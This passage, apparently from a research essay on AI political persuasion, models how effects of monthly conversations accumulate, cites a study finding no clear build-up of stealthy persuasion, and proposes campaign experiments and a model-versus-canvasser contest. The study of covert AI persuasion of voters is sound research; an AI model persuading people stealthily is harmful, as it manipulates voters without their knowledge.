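*Memory across months.* Repeated conversations could matter much more than a single one. Suppose a person has a conversation every month, each adds 13 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives to the next. Just before each new conversation, the remaining effect would level off at

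0.4 × 13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.7 points

The invented example assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. In the study by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that stealthy persuasion built up over time, but most participants encountered the topic too rarely for the study to test this. An experiment with regular, open conversations would test it properly.

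Campaigns could learn a great deal about unpaid audiences by randomly leaving some voters off the lists they already text, then comparing the two groups in turnout records and a separate survey. An average effect of even half a percentage point across the whole list would be large. If 1 per cent of voters reply and the effect on them is 5 points, the expected average is 0.05 points.

A telephone contest between a current model and trained canvassers, both following the full deep canvassing protocol, could change the forecast in either direction, provided the model had true stories to tell. If the model did as well as the canvassers, the poor result of 2025 would look more like a fault of the prompt than a limit of models. If it followed the protocol faithfully and still did much worse, that would be the strongest evidence so far that deep canvassing needs a human speaker. Forecasts for other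 work that relies on shared experience, such as peer support, should then be more cautious, but the models' lead in fact-based argument would be unaffected.
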